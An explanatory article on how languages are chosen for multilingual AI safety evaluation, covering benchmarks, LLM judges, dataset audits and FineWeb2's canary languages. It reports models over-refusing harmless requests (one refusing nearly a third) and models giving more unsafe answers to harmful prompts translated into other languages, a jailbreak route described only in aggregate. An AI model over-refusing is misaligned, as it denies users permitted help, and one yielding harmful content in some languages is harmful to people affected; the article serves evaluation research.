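# Choosing the languages for multilingual safety evaluation

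## What does it mean to test a model's safety in a set of languages?

Multilingual safety evaluation means checking, in more than one language, whether a language model declines harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text; chat assistants run on such models. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, cover between 10 and 20 of them. The 10-to-20 figure comes from *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The choice of languages to test limits what anyone can conclude about the others.

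### From an English prompt to a percentage

An evaluator might want to know how a model handles a Swahili request for help with tax evasion, but most test prompts start out in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other places tested two models with hundreds of prompts in ten languages. It is useful to follow a single prompt through their procedure.

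The institutes first translated the prompts, using both machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results. Even a checked translation can change the test slightly. For example, an English personal name left in a Swahili sentence makes the prompt a mixture of two languages. When the model responded, the Kenyan testers saw Swahili answers that drifted into English, answers to a different question, and a few that just repeated the prompt. It isn't obvious how to count these replies, because they don't help a user who wants to evade tax, but they aren't refusals either. The institutes ended up adding a "not applicable" label for edge cases.

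Next, somebody has to grade the answer. The grader can be a person who reads Swahili or an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to label answers as safe or unsafe. In the joint exercise, both graded the answers, and the person's label was used where they disagreed. The judge recorded no refusal for one Swahili reply that opened with "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't..."). Larger projects usually let the judge grade everything and have people check a sample. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as the judge and had 18 bilingual annotators regrade 3,000 answers, 5 percent of the total. Agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high enough for the judge to be usable, but too low to treat its labels and the annotators' as interchangeable.

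The last step is counting. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer; many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A model could score a perfect zero by refusing everything, so careful evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on prompts in 60 languages and found one, GPT-OSS-20B, that gave unsafe answers to only 0.4 percent of the translated harmful prompts. It also refused 31.8 percent of the harmless prompts that they had built to resemble the harmful ones. (The true over-refusal is probably lower, since expert raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65 percent of the time.)

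Here is what the results might look like for an invented model, with 200 harmful prompts in each language and an invented breakdown of the product's users:

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 200 | Unsafe-response rate | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 1% | 70% |
| French | 4 | 2% | 20% |
| Hindi | 10 | 5% | 8% |
| Swahili | 24 | 12% | 2% |

The four rates average 5 percent. This average tends to be the one number reported in a paper's summary, but among the languages in the table, it is accurate only for Hindi.

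Each row is based on one language slice, the part of a multilingual dataset that is in one language. Slices in the same dataset can differ a lot in quality, so Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 25 of them individually in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for one low-resource language, checked by a single annotator.

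Real results follow the same pattern as the invented ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, on 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. The pooled rate of unsafe answers was 9.3 percent for the five languages other than English and 7.8 percent for all six. Swahili and Tagalog differ by only three answers, which is too few to justify ranking them. The gap between English and the rest is harder to dismiss, although a small automatic classifier graded the answers and no native speakers checked the grades.

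### Why the rates might differ at all

A developer trains a model on general text and then trains it further to refuse harmful requests. This second stage is mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes safety training in other languages as rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, most methods for training and testing safety were also designed with English and other well-supported languages in mind. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational linguistics venues and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

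Ideally, a model that learned to refuse a harmful request in English will recognise and refuse the same request in Swahili. Researchers call this carrying over of behaviour from one language to another cross-lingual transfer. It can fail if the model's internal representation of the Swahili request doesn't connect to what it learned about harm in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some evidence for that mechanism. Literal and culturally adapted versions of a prompt had similar internal representations when they were in the same language, but both were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges.

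English is not always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found both patterns on the same prompts: Olmo-3.1-32B went from 0 percent unsafe answers in English to 13.7 percent after translation, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0 percent to 5.3 percent. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across the benchmark's four languages. Four languages is not many, and a perfect score is little evidence of how either model would do on harder prompts. Still, the gap between languages may be much smaller in the strongest recent models than the older literature suggests. But because the gap varies by model, an evaluator can't infer the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili from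 the rate in English.

### Why nobody tests all 7,000

Testing every language to find where rates are higher or lower is practically infeasible, according to *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024). As the steps above show, each new language needs a translation, someone to check it, and someone to grade the answers or at least check the judge. The ten-language exercise alone needed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

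*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), a study of made-up content in model answers, reports costs for a comparable job. Labels from GPT-4 cost about $77 per language. Human annotation cost $4,581 in total, at $14 an hour, and the researchers needed a long time to find people who could do the work properly. At the GPT-4 rate, labels for 7,000 languages would cost about $540,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But GPT-4 and Gemini wrote so badly in Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil that the researchers could not use them for labelling in those languages. Newer models may well manage those four, but thousands of languages have far less text than Hausa. Machine labelling is least reliable in the languages where human graders are hardest to find.

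Safety test material is especially hard to translate because it is harmful by design. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a well-behaved model will often refuse to translate it, and that recruiting native speakers for this work is costly and slow. Their human check covered 11 of their 60 languages.

Computing is a smaller obstacle, but it still matters. The study of 61 model configurations collected 1.9 million answers in 10 languages, and the same design in 7,000 languages would need about 1.3 billion.

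### What sets languages apart

The difference between languages that most affects cost is how much data they have. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted languages into six classes by their amounts of unlabelled text and labelled datasets. It used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and counted the labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues. In a labelled dataset, people have marked up the examples, for instance as hateful or harmless.

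| Class | Data | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
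| 4 | Very much text, a fair amount of labelled data | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The last two columns show that the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of data. Class 0 languages have a billion speakers between them, more than three times as many as class 2. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), a follow-up, finds that most resources are for institutional languages with many speakers, while small and endangered languages have very little. Official status evidently helps, but Somali's shortage of data shows that it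 is not enough.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. The term is often used loosely. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) notes that researchers have applied it to languages as different as Chinese, with 1.2 billion speakers, and Finnish, with 5 million. Swahili is hard to classify even with a clear definition. Onuoha and colleagues note that it is low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where it falls below the usual cut-off of 0.1 percent. But they put it in the middle tier because a fair number of Swahili datasets are available to developers.

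Apart from data, languages also differ in family, script and dialect. A language family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes German, Dutch and Hindi. A script is a writing system, and one language can have two, as Malay does with the Latin-based Rumi and the Arabic-derived Jawi. A dialect is a variety of a language used in a region or by a social group. The Canadian testers in the joint exercise had to specify the Hong Kong dialect of Cantonese, in traditional characters, before they could translate anything.

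### What the set is supposed to stand for

Linguists also have too many languages to study them all, and in 1978 the linguist Alan Bell supplied useful terms for choosing among them. The sampling universe is every language that a claim is about. The sampling frame is the list of languages that a researcher can draw from, and the sample is the languages that the researcher tests. Sjöberg (2023) later distinguished two kinds of frame, which Ploeger and colleagues adapt to language technology. A catalogue frame, as they use it, contains the languages whose grammatical features are on record, and a corpus frame contains the languages for which datasets exist. In safety testing, the corpus frame is usually the one that limits which languages a researcher can test.

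In the joint exercise, the frame was roughly the set of languages in which the participating institutes had native fluency, and the sample was ten of those, some higher-resourced and some lower-resourced. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, use the established term convenience sampling for choosing languages by the available data, and choosing them by the available annotators works the same way. We can learn a great deal about the ten languages from such a sample, but it gives no particular reason to believe that the other 7,000 behave like them. Better sampling methods exist, and which is best depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, which people often leave unstated.

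An evaluator might make a claim about the average over languages, which was 5 percent for the invented model. To extend that claim beyond the four languages, the evaluator needs a sample that resembles the universe of languages. Four languages picked because data was available could easily give an average that is far too low.

Another is about the worst language, which has a rate of 12 percent in the table. An average can hide how badly a model does in its worst language. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores for several older models in ten languages, where 100 is best, and added a column for the lowest score. ChatGPT beat PaLM-2 on average, 85.6 to 82.2, but its lowest score was worse, 62.6 to 70.1. Vicuna averaged 69.3 and scored 18.4 in Bengali. An evaluator who cares about the worst case should look for languages where problems are likely rather than a representative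 set. Even then, the worst rate in the sample is only a lower bound on the worst rate across all languages, because an untested language may be worse.

The claim may also be about the languages that a product serves. That list is short and known, so a company that offers its assistant in twelve languages can test all twelve. It may then weight each language's rate by its share of users, which brings the invented model's overall rate down to about 1.7 percent, though I would be wary of relying on that figure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since the product may have filters around the model that can fail independently of it.

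People who want to misuse a product don't choose languages in proportion to how many of its users speak them, so a language with 2 percent of the users can account for much more than 2 percent of the harm.

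## Which languages do safety evaluations cover now, and how were they picked?

Claims about a model's multilingual safety usually rest on a few well-known benchmarks. In October 2023, two teams published benchmarks that each cover ten languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, and *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which has fewer languages but many more prompts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve languages. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, runs AILuminate, which grades the safety of AI systems.

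| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts | Where the prompts come from | Stated reason for the languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 3,150 (315 per language) | English, translated by native speakers | Three languages from each of three tiers of web data, plus English |
| XSafety | English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese, German | 28,000 (2,800 per language) | Mostly Chinese, machine-translated, then corrected by professionals | Many native speakers, and models can hold a conversation in them |
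| M-ALERT | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 75,000 (15,000 per language) | English, machine-translated | Capable judges and good translation systems |
| LinguaSafe | English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese, Czech, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian, Serbian, Malay, Bengali | 45,000 | Native, translated and culturally adapted | A mixture of high-, medium- and low-resource languages |
| AILuminate (text) | English, French, limited Chinese | A practice set and a private test set | Written in English first | Models and automatic graders need to cover the language |

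### The reasons behind the lists

Deng and colleagues came closest to a sampling plan. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, the public web archive, into high-resource (above 1 percent), medium-resource (0.1 to 1 percent) and low-resource (below 0.1 percent). For a pilot, they took ten languages from each tier and used Google Translate to put 15 harmful prompts into all 30. They found more unsafe answers in languages with less web data. They then kept three languages per tier for MultiJail.

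The paper states only that these languages were chosen "based on the preliminary study", so it is unclear why Javanese was included and other low-resource languages in the pilot were not. If the pilot results influenced the choice, the benchmark could overstate or understate the difference between tiers. Nearly all of the world's 7,000 languages also fall below 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, so results from three of them are weak evidence about the low-resource tier as a whole.

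Wang and colleagues looked for languages with many native speakers, since an unsafe answer in a large language can harm more people, and for languages that models of the time could handle. These criteria are a sensible way to cover most users, but they don't fully explain the list, which includes French and German but omits Portuguese, a language with far more native speakers than either. Requiring that models already handle the language also excludes most low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues argue that their languages are still low-resource for models, noting that Chinese made up only 0.13 percent of the training text of LLaMA-2, a model from 2023. But that figure describes only one model, and it is a weak reason to treat Chinese as a substitute for Javanese.

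M-ALERT's languages are a convenience sample. Friedrich and colleagues say they chose five European languages because the available judges and translation systems handled these well, and they call the approach "depth-over-breadth". The depth makes M-ALERT's measurements more precise. If a model's true unsafe-response rate is 5 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.2 percentage points with M-ALERT's 15,000 prompts and about 1.2 with MultiJail's 315. M-ALERT can therefore detect differences between Italian and Spanish that would be too small to detect with 315 prompts, but it doesn't cover Thai.

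LinguaSafe uses the same Common Crawl tiers as MultiJail and covers five high-resource languages, five medium-resource languages and only two low-resource ones, Malay and Bengali. Ning and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive safety benchmark for Hungarian and Malay. Part of the material is native text from forums and social media. For the rest, they translated English prompts and adapted many of them so that the harm would make sense locally, which they call transcreation. In a sample of plain translations by a language model, they found errors in 71 percent of the Bengali ones and 36 percent of the Malay ones. Their full procedure, which included human review, reduced these rates to 12 and 3 percent. The amount of work this took may be why there are only two low-resource languages, although they don't give this as a reason.

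AILuminate has added languages slowly. MLCommons began with English prompts and planned to add French, Chinese and Hindi. It added French in February 2025, promising the other two for later that year. MLCommons still lists Chinese and Hindi as in development on a page that also covers its draft jailbreak benchmark, and its *AILuminate Multimodal* mentions "limited Chinese". MLCommons is also preparing a pilot of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages of the Asia-Pacific region. Writers are developing these prompts for each culture, and native speakers check them.

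MLCommons is working with Masakhane, a grassroots organisation of African language researchers, on criteria for including African languages in AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, language models and automatic evaluators don't cover many of these languages well enough for the benchmark. Requiring good coverage is understandable because AILuminate relies on automatic grading, but it means a language can only be added once the technology works reasonably well in it. The languages that have to wait are probably the ones where safety is most uncertain.

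These choices last for years. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to be safe in more languages, tests it on the same ten languages that Deng and colleagues chose in 2023. Researchers also lose track of how the older benchmarks were made. Ning and colleagues describe both MultiJail and XSafety as machine translations of English benchmarks, but native speakers translated MultiJail, and 13 of XSafety's 14 categories started out in Chinese.

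### Which languages recur and which are missing

Counting AILuminate's limited Chinese, the five benchmarks cover 20 different languages, or 40 if repeats are included. English is in all five benchmarks, Chinese is in four, and French, Arabic and Bengali are in three each. Half of the 20 languages are Indo-European. Swahili is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. None are Turkic or Dravidian, although Turkish and Tamil each have tens of millions of speakers, and none are indigenous to the Americas or Australia. Including the joint exercise by AI safety institutes would add Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to the list in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

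The languages that MultiJail and LinguaSafe class as low-resource are Bengali, Swahili, Javanese and Malay. All four have many speakers; Deng and colleagues use a figure of about 285 million native speakers for Bengali. The "low-resource languages" in a benchmark therefore tend to be widely spoken languages with surprisingly little web text. Most languages have few speakers as well as little text, and none of these five benchmarks includes such a language.

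Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) made a wider count in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a systematic review presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They searched Google Scholar, an earlier survey's references and an AI search tool, read 68 studies in full and kept 43, published between June 2021 and June 2025. For each study, they recorded which languages the dataset contained and how the researchers built it and graded the results.

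The datasets contained 111 languages in total, counting regional variants such as Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language. Apart from English, the most frequent were Chinese (22 mentions), French (19) and Italian (18). Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog were among those that appeared only once. A typical multilingual dataset had around 8 or 10 languages, and the four largest had 24, 28, 55 and 107. The total of 111 makes coverage look broader than it is, because the largest dataset alone could account for nearly all of it.

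At least one Indo-European language appeared in 84.6 percent of the datasets, a Sino-Tibetan language in 53.8 percent, and a language from the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa, in 41 percent. Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, appeared in roughly a fifth. Turkic, Dravidian, Uralic and Mongolic languages each appeared in fewer than 11 percent.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also used the six resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. The share of datasets with at least one language from a class falls steadily from 89.7 percent for class 5, the richest in resources, through 69.2, 48.7, 28.2 and 20.5 percent, to 7.7 percent for class 0, the poorest, which contains most of the world's languages. The percentages fit a total of 39 datasets, so 7.7 percent is probably three datasets. Even that count is generous, because a dataset covering fifty languages is included if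 only one of them is in class 0.

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that their review left out papers about a single language, yet ten of the datasets they count cover only one, which is the most common number. It therefore isn't clear whether their figures describe multilingual datasets or non-English datasets in general. The imbalance between classes is so large that it probably holds either way.

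### What researchers study

Yong and colleagues counted papers instead of datasets. They searched Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for publications with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and labelled the languages and topic of each by hand. Of the nearly 300 publications they found, about 28 percent were not about the safety of language models, which left a little over 200. To check the labels, pairs of annotators labelled some of the same papers, and their average agreement was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the question.

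Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as much research as English. The lead of English-only papers widened partly because the whole field grew, including work on other languages. Researchers mostly study other languages in large groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, alongside about 30 other languages. A paper like that has little room to discuss what is particular to Afrikaans, such as how people phrase a threat or which insults are serious. In the EACL review, the ten single-language datasets were likewise a minority, though they were the largest group.

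Yong and colleagues also checked whether papers named the languages they studied. Every paper on a language other than English did, but 50.6 percent of the English-only papers never mentioned English. Readers of those papers have to work out from the datasets that the findings about "language models" are about language models in English.

The keyword filter could somewhat exaggerate English's lead, because much of the relevant work on smaller languages deals with hate speech and offensive language and may not use the word "safety" in the abstract. Including it seems unlikely to close a tenfold gap.

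### What developers report and what guard models cover

Developers usually publish a new model with a report, often called a system card, that describes how they tested it. Yong and colleagues looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Of 24 models with such a report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get unsafe answers). Developers may run tests that they don't publish, and practice may have improved since the count in May 2025, several generations of models ago.

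Yong and colleagues noticed that multilingual red-teaming mostly covers the languages that developers use in the later stages of training. This is a reasonable way to check that training, but a model also picks up some ability in many other languages from its general training text, and people can use it in those languages whether or not the developer supports them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, also reflect this gap in language coverage.

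The numbers are much larger for guard models, which are separate models that flag harmful prompts or answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) notes that PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's developers report 119, which is more than the 111 languages in all the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed. The two counts may treat dialects differently, but public safety datasets probably couldn't confirm coverage of 119 languages, or could do so with only one or two datasets for most of them.

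Here, a guard model covers a language if its developers trained or tested it on some material in that language. Sabadin and colleagues point out that much of this material is machine-translated English. They tested five open moderation systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. A covered language can therefore still have poor protection. The test used hate speech, which is only one of the things a guard model has to detect, so it doesn't establish how well these systems detect harmful requests. Two of the three authors work at a company, Tuteliq, though the paper doesn't evaluate any commercial service.

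### What is inside a single language slice

In August 2026, Onuoha and colleagues audited slices in three languages chosen to represent different resource levels: Hausa (low), Swahili (middle) and French (high).

They looked for datasets in these languages that deal with harmful content or with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For each language in each dataset, they filled in the same 31-field form. The fields include who wrote the text, whether a native speaker reviewed it, how many items there are, how well the annotators agreed, and whether anyone can download the data. They checked the entries against the methods section and tables of the dataset's paper, then the online repository, and finally the files themselves where these were available.

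This was slow, but they found mistakes in their own notes. They had listed one dataset under Hausa that did not include Hausa. Secondary descriptions had suggested that native speakers wrote two other datasets, but the papers' methods sections described prompts machine-translated from English.

For every slice, Onuoha and colleagues then rated six kinds of gap as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- **Provenance:** whether native speakers wrote the text or it came from translation or a language model.
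- **Agreement:** whether the paper reports how well annotators agreed in this language, and how high the figure is.
- **Access:** whether the data is open, restricted or unreleased.
- **Harm coverage:** how many of six categories (hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation) have native material.
- **Reuse:** whether several datasets contain the same underlying text.
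- **Measured quality:** whether one study reports a comparable quality score for two or more of the three languages.

The paper lists 21 named resources, made up of 20 datasets and one re-test of an existing set of prompts. Nineteen of the datasets cover harmful content or jailbreaks, and the other is a Swahili test of AI agents that covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Four of the resources appear under two languages each, so there are 25 language slices in total, with 7 in Hausa, 10 in Swahili and 8 in French. Excluding the re-test leaves 24.

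Onuoha and colleagues say in one passage that they dropped NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset, because its creators never released it, but their main table and totals still include it. Without it, the totals would be 20 resources, 19 datasets and 24 slices.

The seven Hausa slices show how coverage can dissolve. Imagine an evaluator who wants to test a chat assistant in Hausa and finds these seven resources:

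| Hausa slice | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| NaijaOffens | The repository advertises 17,150 tweets, in a folder that doesn't exist |
| HOC | Available only on request; no version of the paper gives its size |
| AfriSenti | 22,155 tweets labelled for positive or negative feeling, not for harm |
| AfriHate | 6,644 tweets labelled for hate and abuse, with good agreement (0.75) |
| LSR | 14 test prompts by a single author, with no native review |
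| TukaBench | 986 prompts in the paper, 300 in the release |
| UbuntuGuard | 278 test dialogues, machine-translated from synthetic text |

Seven safety resources cover Hausa, but for testing whether an assistant refuses harmful requests, they offer only 300 translated prompts, 14 original ones and some synthetic dialogues. AfriHate is a solid dataset, but its labelled tweets are more useful for testing hate-speech detectors. None of the seven covers self-harm.

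UbuntuGuard also provides the cleanest comparison in the audit, because it put Hausa and Swahili through the same process. It translated the same English material by the same method and had one native speaker check 20 samples in each language. It set 70 as the lowest acceptable score for translation quality. The Swahili safety policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released both. Hausa dialogues scored 93.31, so the problem was with the formal policy documents rather than with translation into Hausa in general. I would not read too much into one score from one project, but it is a good example of how the same process can produce better translations in one language than in another.

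Swahili has the most slices of the three languages, but the count is misleading because some slices share tweets. AfriHate's Swahili slice contains relabelled tweets from AfriSenti and from PolitiKweli, a dataset on election misinformation. Another dataset, on political hate speech, merges those two sources with a third and reports 101,014 items. Adding up these datasets counts many tweets more than once, and tests built on them aren't independent. MultiJail's Swahili slice is more reliable, with 315 human-translated prompts.

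Only 6 of the 25 slices have a figure for annotator agreement in their specific language. The lowest is 0.13, for the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, even though the dataset's creators recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories caused the low agreement, because annotators had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, which may not match how people in Kenya think about such speech. That is plausible, though the audit can't rule out other explanations, such as unclear instructions.

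A shortage of resources explains some of these gaps but not all. Provenance and access get steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, but agreement is worst in Swahili. French and Swahili each have native material for four of the six harm categories, while Hausa has it for two. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers responded to a particular election, while French has none. The material available in a language seems to depend a good deal on what a few research groups cared about.

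The ratings are somewhat uncertain. One person rated each slice, and Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well two raters would agree, an omission they criticise in others. They found the datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, so they expect to have missed some.

The choice of languages is a bigger obstacle to generalising. With only one language per resource level, we can't tell whether a gap applies to middle-resource languages or just to Swahili. The languages at the two lower levels are both African, so the effects of region and resource level can't be separated. Onuoha and colleagues chose the three languages partly because each appears in several datasets, which excludes every language that appears in none. Hausa has seven slices, many more than most low-resource languages. With Thai or Hungarian as the middle-resource language, the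 pattern of gaps could have been quite different.

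## How did FineWeb2 use nine canary languages, and does the method suit safety testing?

FineWeb2 is a 20-terabyte collection of web text for training language models, which the company Hugging Face and its academic partners described in a 2025 paper. It doesn't test whether models refuse harmful requests, but its developers had much the same problem as safety evaluators. They had to make decisions for more than 1,000 languages and could run experiments in only a few.

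*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Its software had to identify each page's language, drop near-identical copies and filter out junk such as menus and gibberish. Each step has settings that developers have spent years tuning for English. Most earlier multilingual datasets used nearly the same settings for every language, but these can fail badly outside English. For example, a filter that drops pages with unusually short words would delete a lot of good Chinese text.

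The FineWeb2 team tested each step in nine "canary languages", which they used to predict how a method was likely to behave in many others. They didn't have the computing power to test every language, and many languages have no benchmarks for scoring a model.

| Resources | Canary language | Script | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Chinese | Chinese characters | Sino-Tibetan |
| High | French | Latin | Indo-European (Italic branch) |
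| High | Russian | Cyrillic | Indo-European (Balto-Slavic branch) |
| Medium | Arabic | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic |
| Medium | Hindi | Devanagari | Indo-European (Indo-Iranian branch) |
| Medium | Thai | Thai | Kra-Dai |
| Medium | Turkish | Latin | Turkic |
| Low | Swahili | Latin | Niger-Congo |
| Low | Telugu | Telugu | Dravidian |

The nine languages come from seven families and use seven scripts, which is more variety than most safety benchmarks have. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, a 2024 blog post about an earlier stage of the project, gives diversity of script, family and resources as the reason for the choice, but doesn't describe a formal sampling method. The resource levels simplify the six classes of Joshi and colleagues. Even the two "low" languages have tens of millions of speakers and some labelled datasets, and none of the nine is in the class with virtually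 no data, which contains most languages.

### One design choice, nine experiments

To test whether a filter improved Thai text, for example, the team trained one model on filtered Thai and another on unfiltered Thai, kept everything else the same, and compared the two on Thai tests. They repeated this in the other eight languages. The models were small, with 1.46 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most were trained on about 30 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A single multilingual model would have taken less compute than nine separate ones, but a change in its Thai score might have come from the Hindi text.

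The canary languages helped with the choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before any training began. The tokenizer from Llama 3, a well-known open model, cuts an average Telugu word into about 10 tokens and an average French word into 1.7, so a team that tested only in French would not have noticed the problem with Telugu. Penedo and colleagues chose the tokenizer from Google's Gemma model, which cuts an average Telugu word into 3.5 tokens.

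They also needed tests that could tell good training text from bad after a short training run. On many exams, a small model does no better than guessing. The team tried 197 existing tests, or tasks, across the nine languages and kept 84. They had four criteria:

| Criterion | How they measured it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise during training | Rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over models | 0.5 |
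| Low noise | Mean score divided by its standard deviation across four runs with different random seeds | 20, but lower for tasks with free-text answers |
| Better than guessing | Best final score minus the guessing score, divided by the standard deviation late in training | 3 |
| Consistent ranking | Agreement between successive rankings of the models in the second half of training | None |

Only three of these criteria determined which tests were selected. Penedo and colleagues couldn't find a reliable minimum for consistent ranking, so they recorded it without using it to select tests. They give no value for Swahili and Telugu, probably because too few other datasets had enough text in these languages to train models that they could rank. They also applied the other criteria a little leniently, accepting a Chinese exam collection with a correlation of 0.46 and a Swahili reading test with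 0.44.

Arabic and Chinese had 15 tasks each, while Thai had six and Telugu had five. There is therefore least evidence for some of the languages where problems are most likely.

The same test can also work in one language and fail in another. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In the earlier round that Hugging Face describes, it was reliable in six of seven languages but not in Chinese. The team tried four versions before they found a reliable Chinese one. Native speakers had written that version, while the others were machine translations. Translated safety prompts could easily have the same problem.

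### Formulas that adapt to each language

The program that identifies a page's language also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Two earlier datasets each used a single cut-off for all languages, 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected with different cut-offs and found that no single value suited all nine languages. Models trained on Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8. Models trained on Swahili did well with a cut-off of 0.3, which still removed 64 percent of the pages.

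They then looked for a formula that would come close to the best value in each language:

cut-off = median confidence − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

Both numbers come from the language's own pages, so the formula gives a cut-off for any language, including the many in which nobody trained a model. The cut-off fell within the best range, or just below it, for seven of the nine canaries, but not for Chinese or Hindi. The Hindi cut-off was 0.68, while values from 0.48 to 0.56 worked best. This probably did little harm, since the Hindi scores ranged only from 8.7 to 9.8 percent across all the cut-offs the team tried.

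The junk filters took many more experiments. The team compared several ways of converting an English setting into a setting for another language. One was to remove the same share of text that the English setting removes from English. Another was to set the filter so that it would remove the most extreme 10 percent of a reference text such as Wikipedia. The team trained 207 models for this comparison, which works out to 23 variants (including no filter) in each of the nine languages. For each of the three groups of filters, they kept the variant with the best average rank.

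A good average rank can come from one group of similar languages. *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2023) gives an example in which one method beats another in three of four languages, but those three are closely related Iberian languages and the fourth is Indo-Iranian. The nine canaries are varied enough to make that exact mistake unlikely, but a winning filter could still work poorly for Telugu. The winners had average ranks between 2.2 and 3.2 among seven or eight candidates, so none of them was best in every language.

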